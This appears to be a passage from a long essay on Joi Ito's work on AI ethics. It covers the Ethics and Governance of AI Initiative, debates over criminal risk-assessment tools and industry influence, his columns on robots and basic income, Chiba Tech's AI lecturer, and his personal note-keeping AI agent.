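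*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the data to evaluate language models. It gives them 10,000 such dilemmas, describes each model's choices with nine numbers, and measures how far these lie from the human averages. A small distance shows that a model's choices about car crashes are close to the average choices of visitors to one website. Treating it as a measure of good values would be the kind of reduction that Ito attacks.

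### The Initiative

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which paid for the Initiative, started in January 2017 with $27 million from the Knight Foundation, Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network (eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's investment group), the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta. Its "anchor institutions" were the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. In MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics*, Ito calls it a "dynamic network", rather than a new institution, that would bring computer scientists and social scientists together.

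The two anchors received $5.9 million (78%) of the first $7.6 million in grants, and leaders from the anchors sat on the Fund's board alongside its donors. The other $1.7 million went to seven groups, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. For example, AI Now in New York studied bias in systems such as health care, and ITS Rio looked at how AI was developing in Latin America.

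The work covered three areas: media and the quality of information, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative later widened the third to include people's interactions with autonomous systems in general. In 2018 Ito and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, also taught a joint Harvard–MIT course on the ethics and governance of AI. Zittrain worried that automation can separate big decisions from human understanding and accountability.

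In March 2019 the Initiative gave $750,000 to seven projects on AI and the news, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2019). Some dealt with AI-generated fakes and others with misinformation on messaging apps. The Initiative's Harvard team also advised the experts who drafted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Berkman Klein Center says 42 countries adopted the principles.

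After Ito resigned that September, the Initiative remained active until 2022, according to Caribou's *Evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. The Miami Foundation, the Fund's administrator, commissioned the evaluation to find out how much of the Initiative's impact would last.

### Causes instead of scores

Ito's research for the Initiative examined risk assessment tools, the statistical scores that help American courts decide whom to release. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants, who were much more likely than white defendants to be labelled high-risk and then not reoffend. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people,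 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 10% of those labelled low-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People with a high-risk label | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, people who do not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The label means the same in both groups, yet people in group A who will not reoffend are over six times as likely to get it. No tool can avoid this conflict unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or its predictions are perfect. In practice, the reoffending rates are doubtful because courts usually know only about arrests, and police arrest more people where they patrol more.

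Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argue that this debate misses the prior question of what the scores are for. Ito and Zittrain were among the five authors, and the Fund supported the work. According to the paper, the first assessments, in the 1920s, were clinical interviews meant to find suitable treatment. In the 1970s, courts and prisons began using regression, a method that finds which facts about a person best predict an outcome. These tools relied on facts that nobody can change, such as age and criminal history, so a judge could use a high score to decide against releasing someone, but not to work out how to lower the risk. Later tools added things that can change, such as employment and drug use, but still used regression.

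Regression finds factors that correlate with crime, but those factors may not cause it. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example in which heavy policing of a neighbourhood leads to both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, so a court might send resentful defendants to therapy. The arrests would continue, because the policing that caused them had not changed. Machine learning can find subtler patterns and predict better, but it has the same weakness.

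They would rather have courts test what works, as doctors test drugs. For instance, a court could randomly assign defendants to different kinds of supervision and compare how many in each group committed new crimes. Where that would be unethical or impractical, researchers could compare similar people who happened to receive different treatment. Machine learning would suggest which causes to test. They cite a survey that found only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice interventions in the United States were randomised.

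Ito made the case to a wider public in a *Wired* column, *AI isn't a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror*, where he argues that people use algorithms to predict the future when they should use them to examine their own institutions. The column describes a Pennsylvania county that scored families to decide when to investigate a child's welfare. The program learned mostly from records of public services, which poor families use more, so it treated signs of poverty as signs of danger. Ito would ask instead why a mother had not changed a child's nappy, or why a defendant had missed a hearing.

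Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of missing a hearing, one because he forgets dates and the other because she has no childcare. A reminder might help him and would do little for her, but both get the same risk score. This is the most practical form of Ito's case against reduction, since a court can use it to decide what to find out and what to do next.

It does not replace prediction altogether. A judge must decide today whether to release a defendant, while an experimental trial takes years and yields an average effect. A court with 50 places on a programme and 200 defendants must also predict who would benefit most. Ito grants in the column that prediction is useful, but his view had changed considerably since 2016, when he thought machines might set bail much better than judges.

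American states have taken different approaches to risk assessment. New Jersey adopted it as part of its move away from cash bail. California passed a similar law, S.B. 10, in 2018, but voters rejected it in a November 2020 referendum before it took effect. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023 and lets judges consult a risk score, but they cannot deny release on that basis alone.

### The charge of serving the technology companies

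The most serious criticism of Ito's AI ethics work also centred on S.B. 10. Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student, worked in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months and quit in August 2019, just after Ito first apologised over Epstein. That December, in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame argued that the talk of "ethical AI" Ito promoted fitted a Silicon Valley strategy for avoiding legally binding restrictions.

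Much of the essay is first-hand and quotes emails. It concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016, and which the Media Lab had joined. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a statement to California's court administrators on S.B. 10. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated risk assessment as a technical problem that better data could fix. Their own research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools outright. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership and spend the money on groups that were doing more.

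Ito largely agreed with the critics. He wrote to David Siegel, a hedge fund manager, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as bail scores. In January 2019, Ochigame sat in on a meeting where Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of both DeepMind and the Partnership, discussed how promoting AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". The Media Lab still stayed in the Partnership.

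The claim about a wider strategy is an inference. Ochigame notes that companies published ethical principles and tools for detecting bias in 2018, as scandals were prompting calls for regulation. In 2019 four American cities banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. These events are consistent with a lobbying strategy, but also with companies reacting separately to the same bad press. Ochigame also asserts that most well-funded work on AI ethics suited the industry, without counting grants or papers. Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of research on fair algorithms, provided the closest thing to direct evidence of motive. She recalled in an interview that Microsoft's managers had encouraged that research because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems", which could also mean that they simply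 wanted to obey the law.

Ito and Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment. Ito's emails contain a partial defence, that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be more substantive and that it was "taking the trajectory that these things take". The Partnership's director had told Congress that it was only a resource for policymakers. After the objections, its staff added a line to the final statement that many experts thought courts should never detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted Ochigame's essay in *Economies of Virtue* (2022).

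The Initiative's funding partly supports the charge. None of the Partnership's founding companies was among the Fund's original donors. But according to Ochigame, most of the money came from Omidyar and Hoffman, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. The Fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. Omidyar also finances The Intercept, which disclosed this, so the outlet had no obvious interest in attacking the Fund.

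The Fund's spending fits the charge less well. One of its first grants went to Access Now, a digital rights group, to help European regulators apply the General Data Protection Regulation, a binding law that technology companies had good reason to fear. "Interventions over Predictions" also went well beyond the technical fixes that Ochigame says the industry preferred.

However, the criminal justice work is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Ochigame observes that none of the big companies in the Partnership sold pretrial risk tools, so conceding the tools' flaws did those companies little harm. Facial recognition, which all five sold or developed, is a better test. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Media Lab, had found that facial analysis software made more mistakes on women and people of colour, especially women of colour. That finding could be used by campaigners to argue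 for a ban or by a company to argue for a more accurate product. Such research does not settle which response lawmakers choose, so the companies' lobbying could matter a great deal even if every researcher was honest.

Ito's conduct is harder to defend than the research. He told Siegel that he had doubts about letting social media companies regulate themselves, but he also regarded Siegel as a potential donor. The Siegel family's foundation had already helped pay for Rahwan's paper on society in the loop. Ochigame often saw Ito raise moral concerns with executives while asking them for money. Ito also kept the Media Lab in the Partnership, which let the Partnership keep citing MIT as a member while it advised California on tools that his own researchers wanted courts to reject.

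## His writing on robots, work and generative AI

While the Initiative was running, Ito also wrote a monthly column for *Wired*. In two columns from 2018, he discussed why some societies fear machines more than others and what should happen to people whose jobs machines take, questions that "Resisting Reduction" had mostly left out. After he returned to Japan, he wrote less about policy and began teaching people to use generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request.

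### Why the West fears robots

Ito (2018), in *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, attributed the difference to religion and the history of slavery. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits live in everything, including rocks, tools and homes. Humans are not special in this view, so a humanlike machine does not threaten their status. Ito first heard this argument in the late 1980s from a Japanese professor, who showed a picture of a factory robot that had a cap and a name and was treated as a colleague. In the full column, which the MIT Media Lab republished, Ito also quoted Osamu Tezuka, the creator of the cartoon robot Astro Boy, who linked Buddhism to Japan's "quiet acceptance" of robots.

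The argument about slavery is more original and more speculative. Ito, following the historian Yuval Noah Harari, suggests that people began to see themselves as a special class, entitled to own other things, only when they took up farming. Ownership later made slavery possible on a huge scale, and slaveholders feared revolt. In colonial America they argued over whether converting slaves to Christianity would make them more docile or harder to control. Ito wonders whether this fear of revolt now feeds the fear of robots. He says Japan never had slavery on an industrial scale.

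Fiction gives this idea some support. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rise up and kill almost everyone. Čapek took it from the Czech word for forced labour. But the Czechs had a history of serfdom rather than plantation slavery, so the fear does not seem to depend on industrial-scale slavery. If Ito were right, Christian countries that took no part in the slave trade should fear robots less than Britain or the United States, but he does not make that comparison.

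The religious argument has more problems. Ito calls Shinto Japan's official religion, but the postwar constitution separated religion from the state. The professor's example of Western unease was the Luddites, who smashed automated looms in the 19th century. Those looms were taking their jobs, which is enough to explain the attacks without appealing to beliefs about spirits.

Ito cites no survey. In *Uncanny Valets*, Rees mentions one from 2018 in which 65% of Chinese people expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities. Rees also describes Japan and South Korea as welcoming. This supports a difference between East Asia and the English-speaking countries, but it fits poorly with Ito's Shinto explanation, because neither China nor South Korea is a Shinto country. Rees raises politics, industry and history as other possible causes.

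Familiarity may also matter. In Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, a clinical psychologist says that people are most frightened by the unexpected and that gradual exposure reduces the fear. If so, people in any country with many factory robots should become calmer about them, whatever their religion. The psychologist also thinks attitudes vary too much across the East for a general East–West comparison.

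Japanese attitudes are not uniform either. Ito was quick to explain the whole country's attitudes by its religion, despite his own criticism of reduction. Two months before his column, the researcher Arisa Ema told a Carnegie Council audience that people in Japan used to hear that AI and robots would solve their social problems. In *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema* (2018), she warned that they also create new ones. Yet the simple contrast between Japan and the West spread easily. *Robot Dialectics* (2019), an Oxford Political Review essay on "Western revolutionaries" and "Japanese companions", quoted Ito and drew conclusions about Japanese morality partly from the Japanese word for "man".

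His moral conclusion does not depend on the comparison. He wants people to consider what rights, if any, robots deserve, and he thinks that replacing oppressed humans with oppressed machines would not end the habit of oppression. He cites Kate Darling's account of a US military officer who stopped a test because it seemed inhumane to have a legged robot clear mines by stepping on them. Ito worries about what abusing a robot does to the abuser. That is a reason to discourage cruelty even if robots feel nothing, but it does not by itself justify giving them rights. Stopping the test may also have had a downside, since somebody or something still has to clear the mines.

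Ito ends the column by calling humanity "a bit overrated", a view closer to that of the writers who had criticised his manifesto for keeping humans at the centre.

### Basic income and what it costs

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. In 2018 it was a popular answer in Silicon Valley to the fear that AI would destroy jobs. After years of avoiding an opinion on it, Ito used a column earlier that year to work one out.

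UBI has supporters and opponents among both conservatives and liberals. Some conservatives like it because one payment could replace many welfare programmes, and some liberals like it because it would reach people such as stay-at-home parents, whose work is unpaid. Other conservatives expect it to make people stop working, while other liberals expect employers to cut wages and politicians to cut services.

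The column centers on a line from Luke Martinelli, a researcher at the University of Bath: "an affordable UBI is inadequate, and an adequate UBI is unaffordable." Ito thinks this is roughly true. He estimates that people would need about $1,000 a month to be able to turn down a bad job, and that paying this would cost most countries 5% to 35% of GDP. The United States had about 250 million adults in 2018, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would have cost $3 trillion, which is about 15% of GDP and not much less than the federal government's total revenue that year.

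Ito concludes that a country could pay for this only by ending all its social programmes. Someone whose disability care costs $3,000 a month would then be far worse off with $1,000 in cash. A payment of $200 a month would be much cheaper, but few people could leave a job on it.

His conclusion is too strong, because the total cost overstates the burden. An engineer who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax has lost nothing. A government could therefore keep some programmes if voters accepted much higher tax rates, so the limit is more political than arithmetical.

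A year later, Martinelli (2019) refined the line in *A Basic Income trilemma*, arguing that the dilemma holds for a "full" basic income but that a "partial" one can be both affordable and adequate. A partial basic income loses some of the simplicity that made the idea attractive. For example, a government could pay everyone a modest sum and keep disability and housing benefits for those who need more, but it would also have to keep the offices and forms that go with them.

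Ito prefers a plan from Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook. It would pay lower-middle-income Americans $500 a month through an existing tax credit, and count child care, elder care and education as work. Higher taxes on people earning more than $250,000 would cover the extra cost of $290 billion a year. At $6,000 each, that sum covers about 48 million people, so the plan is cheaper mainly because it is not universal.

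If automation doubled American GDP, the same $3 trillion would be about 7.5% of GDP. In *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, a presentation on a Japanese ministry's website, the economist Tomohiro Inoue (井上) recalls predicting in 2016 that general AI would arrive around 2030 and could bring both explosive growth and severe unemployment. Demand might then fall behind supply and cause a depression, so he thinks a basic income would be needed. In that case, the payments would also support consumer spending. Ito responds to such promises of abundance by noting that the world already grows enough food for everyone but distributes it badly. Similarly, people might not be willing to fund a basic income even if growth made it affordable.

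Ito wanted experiments with universal basic income (UBI), but the one in Finland made him wary. A welfare agency and a group of researchers had proposed paying 550 to 700 euros a month to people with and without jobs. The government left out people with jobs and paid only those on unemployment benefit, so the trial could not show whether a basic income helps workers leave bad jobs for better ones, the effect that interested him most. He had more hope for a trial planned by Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. It would give 1,000 people $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50. Ito ended the column pessimistic about American politics but in favour of trying UBI along with everything else.

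### Generative AI and work

In Japan, Ito wrote for people who wanted to use the new technology themselves. His 2022 book was about web3, internet services that keep their records on blockchains so that no single company controls them. Ito's *AI DRIVEN* (伊藤, 2023), subtitled in Japanese "how AI will evolve the way humanity works", came out within months of GPT-4's release. It opens with two "tectonic shifts": AI arriving in tools that people already use, and AI merging with web3. According to the summary in Japan's National Diet Library, people who learn to use generative AI well will leap ahead, and this has already begun.

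This advice is useful for an individual reader but works poorly for a whole workforce, because the advantage of learning early disappears once everyone has learned. The 2018 column was about what society owes people who lose their jobs, while the book, at least as the library describes it, is about how to be one of the people who benefit.

In a statement that Chiba Institute of Technology published in January 2026, Ito said AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had changed software work from writing code to deciding what to make and directing the AI. He wants engineers to treat AI as a creative partner. He thinks the most important ability is asking questions based on one's own values, not producing known answers. He also praised the "overwhelming speed" at which such engineers could realise their ideas. The Council on Extended Intelligence had rejected speed as a measure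 of progress in 2018, when he was one of its leaders.

### The AI lecturer at Chiba Tech

Ito tries these ideas out at the Henkaku Center, a research centre he directs at Chiba Institute of Technology (*henkaku* means "transformation"). Its main course began in 2021 as an introduction to web3 and added generative AI in 2025. In May that year, the university announced what it called Japan's first "AI university lecturer", which was tested in the course until July. The class had 240 undergraduates, graduate students and working adults.

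Chiba Institute of Technology (千葉工業大学, 2025) describes four steps in how the system works. The system first records a student's assignments, questions and comments in class. The university turns these records into verifiable credentials, which are files with a digital signature that shows who issued them and whether anyone has altered them. A customised version of ChatGPT then reads the credentials and talks with the student, asking questions such as why they reached a conclusion and how it might look from another angle.

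The university also claimed that the credentials prevent hallucination, where language models present invented facts as true, because the AI draws only on certified data. A signature can prove that a student scored 40% on a quiz about blockchains, but it cannot stop the model from explaining blockchains wrongly. A university official later claimed only that the system reduces hallucination.

Asada (浅田, 2026) reported in a magazine for university managers that students' understanding, retention, critical thinking and problem-solving improved, and that about 15% fewer of them quit the course. They used the lecturer most at night, on weekends and the day before class, when human teachers are hard to reach. Asada gives no test scores and does not say what the 15% was measured against. The university had also rebuilt the course around practical projects that year, which may explain some or all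 of the improvement.

A survey of the same course has similar weaknesses. It covers 136 people and compares April with July. The share who had never made a software product fell from 62.5% to 28.7%, and average confidence in their technical skills rose from 2.09 to 3.06 on a five-point scale. Students had learned "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. More than a quarter still said they had never made a product, which is surprising in a course about making them. Higher confidence also doesn't show that students became more skilled, especially when AI writes the code.

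The university has since extended the lecturer to English classes, where it might suggest talking about music to a student who likes it. It also plans AI career advisers, AI office staff and an "AI professor", partly because of money and staffing. Chiba Tech has about 35 students per teacher and has struggled for years with students who drop out or repeat a year. Yasuo Ogawa, its secretary general, told Asada that AI tutoring would give teachers time to update their courses.

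Ito likewise said in 2025 that the aim was to free teachers for more creative work. This fits his original description of extended intelligence, with the whole university as the system to improve. The outcome depends on how the university uses the time it saves, since it could let teachers rewrite their courses or give each of them more students.

The other new project is the School of Design and Science, which Ito launched in July 2025 as the university's first programme in English. Its name shares the words "design" and "science" with the journal that published his manifesto. The artist Sputniko! is one of its first seven faculty members.

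### An agent that keeps his notes

In spring 2026, Ito's website carried a post written in the voice of his AI agent and signed "jibot". It describes Ito's most personal experiment with AI, but the opinions in it may not be his.

The first jibot, from 2003, was a simple program that ran in Ito's online chat room. Members could type in a fact about someone, for example that Alice taught tea ceremony in Kyoto, and the program announced it when Alice next joined. It fell out of use after 2008. In 2020 Ito began keeping linked notes on people, books, places and ideas, and over about four years he built up several thousand pages by hand.

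Language models now do much of this work. The agent turns bookmarks into classified pages, summarises meetings, links the people mentioned to their contact cards, and goes through books chapter by chapter, flagging contradictions. Ito keeps editorial authority over the collection, which has about 4,300 files. The agent also answers messages on Slack, email and X, and adds what it learns there to the notes.

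The post's main claim is that such a system can improve by reading about other people's systems. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a description of a personal wiki maintained by a language model. The agent compared it with Ito's system, which within days had a log of where each piece of knowledge came from and a better check for contradictions. In general, the AI drafts the changes and a person approves or rejects them. According to the post, this process produces "slop" unless the owner has said clearly what the system is for.

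Much of this fits the manifesto. Ito is part of the system he designs, and the machine is there to connect people rather than replace them. His approval of changes is also the kind of negative feedback he thought Silicon Valley lacked, but it works only while he reads them carefully. In 2016 he worried that a judge assisted by a machine would come to trust it and stop checking. A busy university president could easily do the same with a system the post describes as improving "almost in the background".

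The notes fit less well with society in the loop. The agent searches group chats for names, projects and commitments, so the notes contain information about many people besides Ito. In the old chat room, Alice saw what the program had stored about her whenever it introduced her. The post describes no way for people to see or correct their entries in the new system, and Ito alone has the final say.

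A system that helps to improve itself also raises, on a tiny scale, the question of feedback, which Ito hardly discussed in 2017 and does not appear to have returned to. His known statements from 2025 and 2026 are about education, software and his own conduct. None deals with superintelligence or how governments should regulate AI, although he has joined Kazakhstan's AI council. It is therefore unclear whether AI's progress since the manifesto has changed his mind about the singularity.
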